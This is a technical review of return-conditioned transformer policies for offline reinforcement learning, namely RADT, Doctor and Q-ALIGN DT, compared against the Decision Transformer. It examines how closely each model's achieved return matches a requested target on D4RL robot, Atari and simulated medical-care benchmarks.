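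They looked most closely at ant-medium-replay. For every target they plotted, the Decision Transformer's return-to-go ended far below zero, so the robot earned much more than requested. Such an overshoot is hard to correct when most rewards are positive, because the robot would have to stop earning reward or lose some, and the training data probably has few examples with a return-to-go that far below zero.

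They also list ant-medium-replay among the tasks where an older model, the Decision Transformer, earned the same return whatever the target. This can't be strictly true, because its error there was 23.2, below the minimum of 28.6 for a policy that ignores its target. Its return probably changed only slightly with the target, or stayed flat over only part of the target range.

### Is lack of attention the cause?

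Tanaka and colleagues blame the attention mechanism. Attention weights add up to 1, so more attention to states leaves less for returns. They averaged the weights in the first layer of a model trained on ant-medium-replay and found that most of the current state's attention went to state tokens and very little to return tokens. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Decision ConvFormer*, had seen a similar dip at the return tokens in a model trained on hopper-medium.

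However, attention weights are weak evidence of cause. A token contributes its weight multiplied by its vector, so a return token with a weight of 0.02 can matter as much as a state token with a weight of 0.2 if its vector is ten times as long. Later layers could also pick up what the first layer missed. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment by Lawson and Qureshi (2023), who replaced the attention parameters learned on one robot with those learned on another and lost almost no performance. If the parameters that set the weights can be swapped so easily, a map of the weights may reveal little about what drives the behaviour.

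Changing the input is a better test. Kim and colleagues set all return tokens to zero while running policies trained on hopper-medium. The Decision Transformer's score dropped only slightly, while the score of their own model, which mixes tokens differently, fell by more than 40%. So the Decision Transformer made little use of the return on this task, though the test doesn't show whether scarce attention was the reason. Kim and colleagues also measured the score, not its distance from a range of targets.

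Low attention to the return-to-go could also be a symptom of its redundancy during training. The last 20 states and actions often reveal how skilled the player is. If they show a robot stumbling, the model can predict another clumsy action without using the return-to-go, so attending to it does little to reduce the training loss.

Results from *StARformer* (Shang, Kahatapitiya and colleagues, 2021) fit this account. The model uses one transformer to combine the previous action, its reward and the current image within each step, and a second to connect the steps. On Atari games and robot tasks with camera images, it performed about equally well with returns-to-go or with the reward from each step. With no reward information, it still outscored a Decision Transformer that had returns. The two models also process images differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing rewards,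 but it shows that a model can score well from states and actions alone.

### Two direct routes for the target

Tanaka and colleagues' model, the Return-Aligned Decision Transformer (RADT), removes the return tokens from the main sequence, so ordinary attention works only on states and actions. Two added components supply the returns at every layer.

The first, the Sequence Return Aligner (SeqRA), lets each state or action token attend to the returns-to-go up to that step and to nothing else. The weights still add up to 1, but now all of the weight goes to returns. If xᵢ is the vector of the state or action token and zᵢ is the weighted sum of return vectors, the output is

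λᵢ = W[zᵢ ; xᵢ] + b

xᵢ′ = xᵢ + (1 + λᵢ) ⊗ zᵢ

The brackets join the two vectors end to end, and ⊗ multiplies vectors element by element. W and b are learned and start at zero, so λ starts at zero and the return information is at first simply added to the token. The model can then learn to amplify or weaken each part of that information depending on the situation. Tanaka and colleagues call this adaptive scaling and included it because simple addition might leave the state and action information dominant.

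The second component, the Stepwise Return Aligner (StepRA), uses no attention. Two small networks read the return-to-go of a single step j and output vectors γⱼ and βⱼ, which rescale and shift the state vector of the same step:

sⱼ′ = (1 + γⱼ) ⊗ LayerNorm(sⱼ) + βⱼ

LayerNorm brings the numbers in the vector to a standard scale. Action vectors get the same treatment. Suppose one number in the normalised state vector is 2 and β = 0. If a high return-to-go produces γ = 0.5, the number becomes 2 × (1 + 0.5) = 3. If a low one produces γ = −0.5, it becomes 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1. The target thus multiplies the network's internal signals, as in the designs both 2019 groups preferred.

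RADT's additions increased training time modestly, from 363 to 466 seconds for 10,000 iterations, and used slightly more memory. In an earlier version of the paper, RADT also matched or beat the older methods at the usual task of maximizing total reward.

### What the ablation adds

The clearest evidence on the attention diagnosis comes from this ablation, which removes parts of the model to see which ones matter. The table shows the remaining error as a percentage of the Decision Transformer's error on the same task.

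| Task | RADT | SeqRA only | SeqRA only, without adaptive scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 15 | 42 | 74 |
| HalfCheetah | 25 | 32 | 85 |
| Hopper | 36 | 93 | 99 |
| Walker | 50 | 63 | 87 |
| Breakout | 55 | 57 | 72 |
| Pong | 51 | 59 | 86 |
| Qbert | 22 | 24 | 26 |
| Seaquest | 49 | 81 | 86 |

The Ant figure equals the ratio of the two models' errors on ant-medium-replay, so the robot rows apparently come from the medium-replay datasets.

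Scarce attention does not seem to be the whole problem on the robots. The version in the last column uses SeqRA, which attends only to returns, yet 74% to 99% of the error remained. An earlier version of the paper reports even weaker results from a similar comparison. Without scaling, attention to returns reduced the error by 27% on Ant and 2% on Hopper, but raised it by 3% on HalfCheetah and 21% on Walker. On Qbert, however, the same change removed about three-quarters of the error.

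On the simulated robots, the error of a model with StepRA alone was only 19% to 59% of the Decision Transformer's, even though its attention layers never receive return tokens. Attention to returns is therefore not necessary for tracking the target well, and on most of these tasks it isn't sufficient either.

All versions learn from the same log by predicting the same actions, so the large differences between them must come from how the return enters the network. The evidence supports a broader diagnosis than the original one, namely that the Decision Transformer uses the return too little and that letting the return directly rescale the other signals helps more than extra attention.

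The case for SeqRA is weaker on robots than on Atari. In halfcheetah-medium, for example, the average episode earns about 4,770 points over 1,000 steps, so the 20 returns-to-go in the context window typically differ by less than 100 points. Any weighted average of them is therefore close to the latest value. *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* (2026) argues that the history of returns-to-go is theoretically unnecessary and harms performance. Its proposed model receives only the current return-to-go, through a method close to StepRA. But the paper's argument is about achieving high scores, not matching a target return, and RADT had the lowest error when it used both SeqRA and StepRA.

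Rewards are rarer on Atari, and a sequence of past returns-to-go shows when the agent last scored. With StepRA alone, 61% of the error remained on Breakout, 24% on Qbert, 91% on Pong and 95% on Seaquest. SeqRA alone did better on Pong, where 59% remained, and Seaquest, where 81% remained.

The table doesn't show which of the smaller differences exceed the noise, because Tanaka and colleagues report each standard error only as a multiple of the Decision Transformer's standard error. On Walker, for example, RADT's is 2.78 times as large. With only three training runs per model, the gap between 55% and 57% on Breakout is weak evidence of a real difference, but the gap between 15% and 74% on Ant is probably real.

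### Results by task

The largest gain that Tanaka and colleagues single out was on ant-medium-replay, where the error fell from 23.2 to 3.5. The error barely changed on halfcheetah-medium, falling from 36.9 to 36.3. They report that RADT's response curve was closer to the diagonal than the older models' curves on all robot tasks except halfcheetah-medium.

They also tested StARformer and Decision ConvFormer. They replaced the per-step rewards that StARformer normally receives with returns-to-go. StARformer had the largest average error of all the models on both robots and Atari, as one might expect, since it performs well without any reward information. On Walker, it earned about the same return whatever the target.

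Decision ConvFormer replaces attention with convolution, a weighted sum over neighbouring tokens whose weights stay fixed after training. Its filters cover only the current and previous steps, so the sum always includes the latest return-to-go. It had the smallest average error among the older models. This fits the zeroing test, where its behaviour depended heavily on the return-to-go. But on ant-medium-expert, its achieved return hardly changed with the target, so how much a model uses the return-to-go can depend on the dataset.

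The paper gives two different figures for the average reduction in error relative to the Decision Transformer. The last row below comes from averaging the errors in the paper's task-by-task results.

| Source of the figure | Robots | Atari |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 54.9% | 34.4% |
| Results | 44.6% | 65.5% |
| Recalculation from the task errors | 44.8% | 68.8% |

The introduction probably reports the remaining error as the reduction in error. A 44.6% reduction leaves 55.4% of the error and a 65.5% reduction leaves 34.5%, and both remainders are close to the introduction's numbers. The correct reductions are about 45% on robots and 69% on Atari.

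The Atari average depends heavily on Qbert. The reduction in error is 78% on Qbert and 48.9% on the other three games, which implies that Qbert accounts for about two-thirds of the Decision Transformer's total error on the four games. If each game's percentage counts equally, the average reduction is 56%.

Qbert is also where the two groups' findings conflict. Chen and colleagues reported a high correlation between target and return on every task, including Qbert. In the earlier version of their paper, Tanaka and colleagues found no such correlation on Qbert for the older models and noted that returns on Atari tended to exceed the targets. Each group trained its own models and chose its own targets, and either difference could explain the conflict.

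The comparison may favour RADT somewhat, because Tanaka and colleagues ran the older models with the default settings from the original papers or code but varied RADT's settings by dataset. For example, RADT has two layers on hopper-medium and three on the other robot datasets, and it uses larger vectors on halfcheetah-medium and ant-medium-expert. Tuning is unlikely to explain a drop from 23.2 to 3.5, but it could account for part of the smaller gains.

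### Why halfcheetah-medium barely improved

Both models did worse on halfcheetah-medium than a policy that always earns the midpoint, which would have an error of 28.6. An error of 36.9 is about what a policy would have if it always earned 20 or always earned 80 on the scale.

Tanaka and colleagues attribute the difficulty on this dataset and on ant-medium to an extremely uneven distribution of returns. A simpler version of this explanation, that the dataset spans few returns, doesn't hold up. *Skill Decision Transformer* (2023) lists the range for each dataset:

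| Dataset | Lowest return | Mean | Highest return |
|---|---|---|---|
| halfcheetah-medium | −310 | 4,770 | 5,309 |
| halfcheetah-medium-replay | −638 | 3,093 | 4,985 |

Both ranges are about 5,620 points wide, yet RADT removed 75% of the error on what is apparently the medium-replay dataset. The number of episodes doesn't explain the difference either. *Decision Transformer under Random Frame Dropping* (2023) lists 1,000 episodes in halfcheetah-medium and only 202 in medium-replay.

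The datasets differ in how returns are spread within the range. *Semi-Supervised Offline Reinforcement Learning with Action-Free Trajectories* (2022) describes the returns in halfcheetah-medium as very concentrated, like a bell curve with a small variance. The low minimum must then come from a few failed episodes, which the 5% cut probably removes. That would leave all seven targets in a narrow band, where the scale magnifies small misses. If the band were 500 points wide, an error of 36 on this scale would be only 180 points of return, or 1.5 points on the D4RL scale.

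But a narrow band can't be the whole explanation, because a policy that tracked its target within the band would still have a low error. The source of the variation probably matters too. The medium dataset comes from a single policy, so its returns differ only because of that policy's random choices and the starting position. Suppose each of 1,000 actions includes independent noise that affects the return equally. The correlation between the first action's noise and the return is then 1/√1000, or about 0.03. Using the target could therefore reduce the model's squared error on that action by at most 0.1% of the noise variance, so training provides almost no signal for using it. In a medium-replay dataset, a higher return usually means that a better version of the agent was acting, which changes every action in a consistent way.

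Chen and colleagues' scores fit this account. They compared a Decision Transformer with a high target to a model that copies the whole log without any target:

| Robot | Medium: with target | Medium: copying | Medium-replay: with target | Medium-replay: copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 42.6 | 43.1 | 36.6 | 4.3 |
| Hopper | 67.6 | 63.9 | 82.7 | 27.6 |
| Walker | 74.0 | 77.3 | 66.6 | 36.9 |

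On the medium datasets, the request made little difference. On the medium-replay datasets, it made a large one.

The copying model's score of 43.1 on halfcheetah-medium is a raw return of about 5,070 points, 300 more than the average episode it copied. This is probably because a model trained with squared error learns the average action, which removes the noise from the original policy's movements. If that noise made some episodes worse, a policy without it can't reproduce those episodes on request. The return would then stay near the upper end of the band for every target, in line with the estimate of 80.

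No one has tested this explanation directly. A test could compare two HalfCheetah logs with the same distribution of returns, one from a single noisy policy and the other from several steady policies of slightly different skill. RADT should track its targets only on the second log if the source of the variation matters, and on neither if concentration alone explains the failure. Yang and Zhang later remeasured several of these models and also found that HalfCheetah policies hardly respond to the target.

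## Doctor, which checks each action against its predicted value

RADT makes a network respond more strongly to its target, but it can't add examples where the log has few. In hopper-medium-replay, the average return is 467 and the highest is 3,192, so most episodes must have returns near the bottom of the range. But in halfcheetah-medium, low returns are rare. In *Double Check My Desired Return*, Pei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that a Decision Transformer trained on hopper-medium-replay followed its target only where the log had many similar returns. They built Doctor, a model that predicts the value of each action it considers, to improve tracking where the log has few examples.

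A value function can help when no logged episode has the target return, because it can combine parts of different episodes. Suppose a log contains two kinds of episode that pass through the same state halfway. One earns 5 points before that state and 5 after it, and the other earns 1 before and 1 after. No episode has a return of 6, so a conditioned policy has no example to copy. A value function computed from the best continuation gives the 1-point start a value of 1 + 5 = 6. An agent with a target of 6 could therefore choose the 1-point start and then the 5-point finish.

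### How Doctor learns

Doctor's transformer reads four steps of an episode at a time. Training hides at least 60% of the returns, states and actions, and the model learns to reconstruct them. Unlike a Decision Transformer, it can use later steps to reconstruct earlier ones. Training sometimes hides everything after a certain point, so the model also learns to predict the next action from the past alone.

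This design follows the masked trajectory model (MTM) of Wu and colleagues (2023), and Pei and colleagues expected it to generalise better to rare returns. Masking may also make the model rely more on the return, because it hides most of the recent states and actions from which the model could otherwise predict the next action.

A small additional network, the value head, predicts the return that will follow an action. Training compares its prediction with the reward just received plus the discounted prediction for the next logged action. If u is that sum minus the current prediction, the loss is

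|ν − 1(u < 0)| × u²

where 1(u < 0) equals 1 if u is negative and 0 otherwise. At ν = 0.5, this is ordinary squared error, and the prediction settles at the average. Doctor uses ν = 0.7 for the robots, which makes an underestimate cost 0.7/0.3 = 2.3 times as much as an overestimate of the same size. The prediction then settles above the average, at a point known as an expectile. The aim is to approximate the value of the best logged action without asking the network about actions that the log doesn't contain.

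The technique comes from *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021), which proves that the expectile reaches the maximum only as ν approaches 1. At ν = 0.7, it can be far below the maximum. For example, if the possible next actions are worth 0 and 10, the expectile is 7 when they are equally common in the log, but 2.1 when the better one makes up only 10% of it. Doctor's values therefore lie between the behaviour policy's average and the best possible return, and they are furthest from the best where good actions are rare.

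### The check at each step

When Doctor acts, it repeats four operations:

1. Draw N returns at random from a narrow window around the current return-to-go. In the main robot test, N is 300 and the window extends 5% of the dataset's highest return in each direction, or about 160 points on hopper-medium-replay.
2. Feed each drawn return to the model, which proposes an action and predicts its value.
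3. Take the action whose value is closest to the actual return-to-go.
4. Subtract the reward from the return-to-go and adjust for discounting.

Suppose the return-to-go is 50, and requests for 48, 50 and 52 produce actions with predicted values of 44, 46 and 49. Doctor takes the third action because its predicted value is closest to 50. This in effect corrects for the model's undershooting by requesting slightly more. Doctor can only choose among actions the model produces for targets within the window, so if those actions don't depend on the target, all 300 proposals are the same and the check makes no difference.

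The check adds little time because the model processes all the candidates in one batch. Pei and colleagues measured 0.013 seconds for Doctor, compared with 0.010 for a Decision Transformer.

Discounting could be a larger problem. The paper's formulas shrink rewards by 1% for each step into the future, in both the return and the value, but its error figures compare undiscounted totals. A robot that earns the same reward at every step and falls after 300 steps gets 95% of the discounted return it would have earned by lasting 1,000 steps, but only 30% of the undiscounted total. If Doctor's code discounts its targets as the formulas do, its value head would give these two episodes nearly the same value at the start.

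### When no action has the right value

Pei and colleagues justify the check by assuming an optimal value function, which gives the exact return of each action if every later action is the best possible. They write that, for a target below the maximum, actions with values close to the target "may exist", and that choosing one aligns the expected return with the target.

In a deterministic environment without discounting, this works perfectly if some action's value equals the target. Suppose the target is R and the action gives a reward of r. The best return from the next state is then R − r, which is also the remaining target. The best action there again matches the remaining target, and this repeats until the episode ends with a total return of R.

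If no action has that value, the rule can miss a target that was within reach. Consider a game with two moves, where all the reward comes at the end:

| First move | Second move | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Left | A | 10 |
| Left | B | 4 |
| Right | Only option | 7 |

The optimal value is 10 for left and 7 for right. With a target of 4, the rule picks right because 7 is closer to 4, and it earns 7, a gap of +3. Going left and then choosing B would have earned exactly 4. An ordinary conditioned policy with unlimited data would take that path, because only left ever led to a return of 4.

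Doctor's narrow window offers some protection. If the highest return is 10, Doctor would request returns between 3.5 and 4.5, and a well-trained model would then propose only moving left. But if the log has few episodes with a return near 4, the network may generalise from those with a return of 7 and also propose moving right, and the check would then select the wrong move. The protection is therefore weakest for rare returns, which Doctor was meant to handle.

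A more reliable check would use the whole range of returns that can follow each action. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, describe such an algorithm for agents that should bring an expected total into a requested range instead of maximising it. In the example, left can lead to anything from 4 to 10 on average, depending on how the agent mixes A and B, while right can lead only to 7. If the target is 4, the agent goes left because only the range for left includes 4.

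When the target lies outside the range of every action, the algorithm chooses at random between an action that leads too high and one that leads too low. If the target is 4, one action always earns 0 and another always earns 10, taking the second 40% of the time makes the average gap zero. The mean absolute error over episodes, however, is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 6 = 4.8. Doctor's rule would always take the action worth 0, which gives an average gap of −4 but a slightly lower mean absolute error of 4.

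Dima and colleagues guarantee the average only for environments with finitely many states, known transition probabilities and no state that can recur. For a single score, they report promising preliminary experiments with learned ranges. Doctor does not estimate the lower end of each range. A second value head with ν well below 0.5 might do so, since it would lean towards the worst logged continuation instead of the best.

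Long episodes give the rule more chances to recover, though the resulting behaviour can be odd. Suppose a robot can earn up to 5 points per step for 1,000 steps and has a target of 2,500. Wasting one step loses at most 5 points, so an optimal value function rates every first action at nearly 5,000. The rule picks the action with the lowest value, standing still, because it is closest to the target. It keeps doing so until 500 steps remain. The robot can then earn at most 2,500 points, so it runs at full speed to the end. It hits the target exactly, but a game studio that wanted an opponent of medium skill would get one that does nothing for half the game and then plays like an expert. Doctor's narrow window and imperfect value estimates make this extreme case unlikely.

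The check also depends on the absolute level of its predictions. If they are all 10% too high, an action with a predicted value of 50 leads to about 45. Yang and Zhang warn that values learned from a fixed log are prone to this bias, and their method uses only the order of the values.

### Tracking on the simulated robots

Pei and colleagues removed varying amounts of the best episodes from hopper-medium-replay and plotted response curves for the resulting datasets. Doctor's curves were closer to the diagonal than those of a Decision Transformer, MTM or QT, which uses a value function during training to favour high returns. MTM, which has masking but no check, also had curves closer to the diagonal than the Decision Transformer and QT, so part of Doctor's advantage probably comes from masking.

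An ablation separates the two components. The table shows mean absolute errors from three training runs, with the variation Pei and colleagues report.

| Dataset | Doctor | Without the check | Without random masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| halfcheetah-medium | 16.2 ± 5.8 | 26.2 ± 5.1 | 32.3 ± 4.6 |
| hopper-medium | 10.4 ± 3.3 | 12.9 ± 2.7 | 14.5 ± 2.4 |
| walker2d-medium | 12.0 ± 8.1 | 28.6 ± 7.3 | 24.1 ± 6.6 |

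The check reduced the error by 58% on Walker, 38% on HalfCheetah and 19% on Hopper. The reduction on Hopper is small compared with the variation between runs. On HalfCheetah and Hopper, random masking had a larger effect than the check.

The targets run from zero to the highest return in each dataset, and the errors seem to be on a scale where that range is 0 to 100. The errors are probably not in D4RL points, because on that scale a HalfCheetah policy that always earned the dataset's highest return would have an error of about 21, below the 32.3 in the table. If the targets are evenly spread from 0 to 100, a policy that ignores them has an error of at least 25. Without the check, the model did no better than that on HalfCheetah or Walker. The full model did better on both, so the check seems to have made a real difference there.

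Pei and colleagues also varied the number of candidates, N, from 2 to 300 on hopper-medium-replay without its best 10% of data. The response curve moved closer to the diagonal as N grew, though the plot showing this has no error figures. A larger N could have made the match worse, because among many candidates, one may appear closest to the target only because of an error in the value head. That effect evidently didn't outweigh the benefit of more candidates here.

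Across six medium and medium-replay datasets, Doctor's errors added up to 59.2, compared with 63.8 for RADT, 104.3 for the Decision Transformer and 148.6 for QT. But RADT had a lower error than Doctor on five of the six. Doctor's lower total comes entirely from halfcheetah-medium, where its error was 16.2 and RADT's was 36.3.

That comparison is doubtful. The errors for RADT and the Decision Transformer on this dataset are identical to those in Tanaka and colleagues' paper, so Pei and colleagues apparently copied them. Tanaka and colleagues' targets probably lay in a narrow band near the dataset's average return, whereas Doctor's started at zero. Doctor's result suggests that it can slow the robot down over a wide range of returns, including returns rare in the log, but not that it can make the fine distinctions RADT failed to make.

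### Three targets in a maze

In a demonstration with a ball in a small maze, the reward at each step is exp(−d), where d is the distance from the goal, and an episode lasts 300 steps. Pei and colleagues show one trajectory for each of three targets:

| Target | Achieved return | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37.80 | +27.80 |
| 40 | 46.85 | +6.85 |
| 80 | 80.16 | +0.16 |

The achieved returns rise with the targets, and the return at the highest target is almost exact. Pei and colleagues describe the return at a target of 40 as precisely controlled, but it was 17% too high. Between the two lower targets, the achieved return rose by only 0.3 points for each point the target increased.

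The lowest target, a return of 10, may have been impossible. Pei and colleagues point out that even a ball that never moves earns a positive return. To finish with 10, the ball would need an average reward of 0.033 per step, equivalent to staying about 3.4 units from the goal throughout. They don't give the lowest return possible in the maze, so the gap of 27.80 could come from the environment, the policy or both.

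### Cautious and aggressive treatment

Pei and colleagues also tested Doctor on *EpiCare*, a benchmark of simulated medical care by Hargrave, Spaeth and Grosenick. Each patient has a hidden disease state, and the agent sees only symptoms. At each step the agent chooses one of 16 treatments, which may lead to remission, a change in the disease or an adverse event. The return includes a reward for remission and penalties for treatment, symptoms and adverse events. The benchmark's Hugging Face page lists 131,072 episodes per data file, each with at most eight steps.

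Doctor learned from the records of a simulated clinician who can't see the disease state and avoids treatments that would worsen a severe symptom. Pei and colleagues set targets of 0.4 and 0.8 times the highest return in the data and compared the results with those of a model that copies the clinician.

| Target, as a share of the highest return | Average return, compared with copying | Adverse events, compared with copying |
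|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | +22% | −52% |
| 0.8 | +65% | −40% |

Doctor responded more to the change in target than the Decision Transformer and MTM, which hardly changed their behaviour. But it can't have been accurate at both targets, because the target doubled from 0.4 to 0.8 of the highest return while Doctor's average return rose only by a factor of 1.65/1.22 = 1.35. If Doctor hit the lower target exactly, it achieved only 0.54 when the target was 0.8. If it hit the higher one exactly, it achieved 0.59 when the target was 0.4.

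In the first of the benchmark's eight simulated diseases, Hargrave and colleagues found that a model copying the same type of clinician averaged 41.5. If Doctor's percentages held there, it would average about 51 at the lower target and 68 at the higher one. Doctor would then match the lower target only if the highest return in the data were about 127, and the higher target only if that return were about 86.

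Chance probably makes these targets harder to hit. The highest return in the data presumably belongs to a patient who recovered quickly at little cost, and perhaps no policy can average 80% of that over all patients. Doctor's value head may add to the problem. If a treatment cures half of all patients, with a cure worth 10 and anything else worth 0, its average value is 5, but its expectile is 8 at ν = 0.8, Doctor's setting for EpiCare. Doctor could therefore choose this treatment for a target of 8 and earn 5 on average. Kostrikov and colleagues warned that a single loss of this form gives credit for "lucky" outcomes. Their method uses a second network to average over chance and applies the expectile only to the choice of action.

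Compared with the higher target, the lower target reduced adverse events by 20% and the average return by about 26%. But a target return doesn't specify how the return should be lowered. Doctor could also have met a lower target with ineffective or expensive treatments, so a user who wants safer treatment would have to check for adverse events separately.

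## Q-ALIGN DT, and what changes when older models are measured again

Doctor depends on the absolute level of its predicted values and has to check them at every step. Q-ALIGN DT, which Yang and Zhang presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, uses a value function only during training, and only to decide which of two actions is better. The trained policy acts like an ordinary Decision Transformer, without comparing candidate actions.

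### Penalising only the wrong order

The model learns to predict logged actions and states in the usual way, and training adds one more test. The policy reads the same stretch of an episode twice, once with the logged returns-to-go and once with all of them shifted by the same random amount δ. Call the two resulting actions a and a′. If δ is positive, a′ should be worth at least as much as a, and if δ is negative, at most as much. The penalty is

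|Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a)| if the order is wrong, and 0 otherwise

Suppose the logged return-to-go leads to an action worth 400 and a higher return-to-go leads to an action worth 390. The penalty is 10, and training pushes the second action towards a higher value while treating the 400 as fixed. If the second action were worth 401 or 900, the penalty would be 0.

Yang and Zhang also tried a version that keeps widening the difference after the order is right. The score fell from 102.5 to 42.9 on hopper-medium and from 95.1 to 14.3 on walker2d-medium. They suspect this version pushes actions into regions where the value function is unreliable.

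The random shifts are surprisingly large, with a standard deviation of 10,000 or 15,000 points on the simulated robots. Hopper's whole range from 0 to 100 on the D4RL scale is only about 3,250 points. About three-quarters of the shifts on Hopper are larger than that, so the penalty seldom compares two nearby in-distribution targets directly. On halfcheetah-medium, a standard deviation of only 500 gave a score of 43.3, about the same as with no penalty, while values from 1,000 to 50,000 gave about 65 to 67.

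### From the right order to the right level

Achieved values can be in the right order without matching their targets. A policy that earns 60 + 0.2 × target always earns more for a higher target, but it earns 60 when the target is 0. Even a policy that earns the same amount for every target gets no penalty, because equal values don't count as a violation.

The levels must therefore come from the rest of the design. The supervised loss ties each logged return-to-go to its action, and the return-to-go gives the policy feedback during an episode. If a robot earns too much early on, its return-to-go drops too fast, and a policy with the right order then switches to less valuable actions. A thermostat works the same way, since it only has to detect whether the room is too warm or too cold. If the order were reversed, an early surplus would make the robot run faster and increase the surplus.

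Feedback of this kind could help where the log has few examples. On halfcheetah-medium-expert, Q-ALIGN DT's error was 1.2 points, although the log probably has few episodes between the medium and expert returns. A robot that can earn either 5 or 10 points per step can reach 7,500 in 1,000 steps by earning 5 per step for half of them and 10 per step for the other half. Yang and Zhang observed that the policy can delay earning reward until later in the episode.

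The penalty orders the values of single actions, not the returns of whole episodes. Suppose going left in a game leads to a choice between 10 points and 0, while going right always earns 8. If the value function assumes good play later on, left is worth 10, so a policy that goes left for a high target and right for a low one orders its action values correctly. But if the policy would pick the 0-point option after going left, whatever the target, it earns 0 when the target is high and 8 when it is low. The penalty doesn't correct that second move because its value is the same for every target. The supervised loss should correct it if the log has enough examples.

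Yang and Zhang used target returns to request running speeds between 0 and 3 from policies trained on halfcheetah-medium-expert. They tried 40 targets around a rough guess to find the best ones for the lowest and highest speeds, then interpolated between those two for the other speeds. Each step loses one point per unit of error in speed, plus a penalty for movement. Over 200 steps, Q-ALIGN DT averaged −142, so its speed was off by at most 0.71 on average. The Decision Transformer averaged −765. A robot that stood still would score about −300 if the requested speeds were evenly spread. Because the calibration removes errors in level at both ends, the result shows that speed changes almost linearly with the target return, but it doesn't show that the policy earns the return requested.

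### Training the value function with raised targets

The value function learns to predict the reward for an action plus 0.99 times the value of the next action. Q-ALIGN DT takes that next action from the policy, with the return-to-go raised by a fixed amount Δ. With Δ = 0, the value function stays close to the value of the logged behaviour. Yang and Zhang prove that, assuming exact updates, it approaches the value of the best behaviour the log supports when Δ is very large. On the robots, they use Δ from 500 to 10,000 points.

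This step is essential for tracking. When Yang and Zhang froze the value function after its initial training on the log, the average error rose from 11.3 to 24.5 on the medium-replay datasets, from 9.2 to 28.0 on medium and from 6.8 to 16.9 on medium-expert. On the first two groups, that is worse than a plain Decision Transformer, whose errors were 20.3 and 25.3. Most of the increase was at low targets, where the robot failed within the first few steps and earned almost no reward. They suggest that low returns come from many different kinds of poor behaviour, which a value function based on the logged behaviour barely separates.

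On halfcheetah-medium, where Δ was varied from 0 to 10,000, larger values generally gave higher scores but mildly increased the tracking error. The error was also higher near Δ = 0, because low targets failed, so a moderate Δ is best for tracking. The setting chosen for this dataset was 10,000, the largest value compared.

The discount factor of 0.99 is a possible weakness. A reward of 2 points that arrives 100 steps from now has a discounted value of 0.73, less than a reward of 1 point now, although it contributes twice as much to the return. Yang and Zhang argue that discounting does no harm because they use only the order of the values, but this assumes that discounting preserves the order.

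### What the smaller policy class proves

Yang and Zhang also offer a theoretical reason for the lower error. The finite-data bound of Brandfonbrener and colleagues grows with the fourth root of log|Π|, where |Π| is the number of policies the model can represent, and requiring the right order reduces |Π|.

Take a single state with |A| actions and |G| targets. A policy that assigns one action to each target can do so in |A|^|G| ways. If the value of the action must never fall as the target rises, the number of ways is the binomial coefficient

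C(|G| + |A| − 1, |G|)

With 3 actions and 5 targets, the restriction reduces 243 policies to 21.

The counting is correct, but taking the fourth root removes most of the benefit. With 100 actions and 100 targets, log|Π| falls by 71%, while its fourth root falls by only 26%. In the experiments, the mean error was 58% lower than the Decision Transformer's. A lower upper limit on the error also doesn't imply that the error itself is lower.

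The bound doesn't strictly apply to the policies in the count, either. It requires a limit on how much log-probabilities can vary, but a policy that always takes one action gives the others a probability of 0, whose logarithm is minus infinity. The count also treats the order as a fixed rule, while in practice it is a penalty based on a value function that is still being trained. Yang and Zhang fairly call the result a theoretical intuition, and the case for the method rests on its experiments.

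### Errors on nine datasets

Yang and Zhang retrained the older models with their official code and tested all of them at targets 100 points apart. The table gives root mean squared errors in D4RL points, averaged over five training runs. A policy that always scored 50 would have an error of about 29.

| Dataset | Q-ALIGN DT | Decision ConvFormer | RADT | Decision Transformer | QCS | QT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
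| halfcheetah-medium-replay | 17.8 | 28.7 | 50.2 | 30.9 | 28.1 | 28.3 |
| hopper-medium-replay | 10.1 | 12.7 | 6.5 | 11.4 | 27.5 | 39.7 |
| walker2d-medium-replay | 6.4 | 14.1 | 14.3 | 18.7 | 20.6 | 35.9 |
| halfcheetah-medium | 12.4 | 28.9 | 25.2 | 29.2 | 28.9 | 28.1 |
| hopper-medium | 8.4 | 16.0 | 15.0 | 16.1 | 32.2 | 31.4 |
| walker2d-medium | 6.3 | 16.7 | 18.7 | 30.7 | 40.9 | 38.3 |
| halfcheetah-medium-expert | 1.2 | 17.9 | 17.6 | 19.8 | 44.0 | 21.2 |
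| hopper-medium-expert | 11.7 | 12.2 | 8.2 | 16.9 | 24.9 | 21.4 |
| walker2d-medium-expert | 6.8 | 13.6 | 10.2 | 18.9 | 48.4 | 63.7 |
| Mean | 9.0 | 17.9 | 18.6 | 21.4 | 32.8 | 34.2 |

Q-ALIGN DT has the lowest error on seven datasets. RADT does better on hopper-medium-replay and hopper-medium-expert, though the hopper-medium-expert difference is small compared with the variation between runs. RADT's mean error depends heavily on halfcheetah-medium-replay. Without that dataset, it would be 14.4, below Decision ConvFormer's 16.5.

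Q-ALIGN DT's advantage comes partly from the penalty and partly from a small convolution that the model applies before its attention layers. The Decision Transformer's mean error was 21.4. Adding the convolution alone reduced it to 19.3, adding the penalty alone reduced it to 12.8, and adding both reduced it to 9.1.

### Why models that push towards high value stop responding

QT and QCS, the two models with the largest mean errors, use value functions to earn as much as possible. Hu, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Q-value Regularized Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, train QT to copy logged actions and to choose valuable ones at the same time. If a is the logged action and π the policy's action, the loss is

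(π − a)² − αQ(s, π)

where α sets the weight of the value term. A simple case shows what this does to the target. Let an action be a single number and let Q = −(π − 1)², so the best action is 1. The loss is then smallest at

π = (a + α) / (1 + α)

Suppose the logged actions for a low, a medium and a high target are 0, 0.5 and 1. With α = 4, the policy chooses 0.8, 0.9 and 1 instead. Its action still rises with the target, but only a fifth as much, and a low target now gets nearly the best action.

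When QT acts, it also tries several targets at each step and takes the action with the highest predicted value. This suits someone who wants the highest return, but it gives no special role to the return a user asks for.

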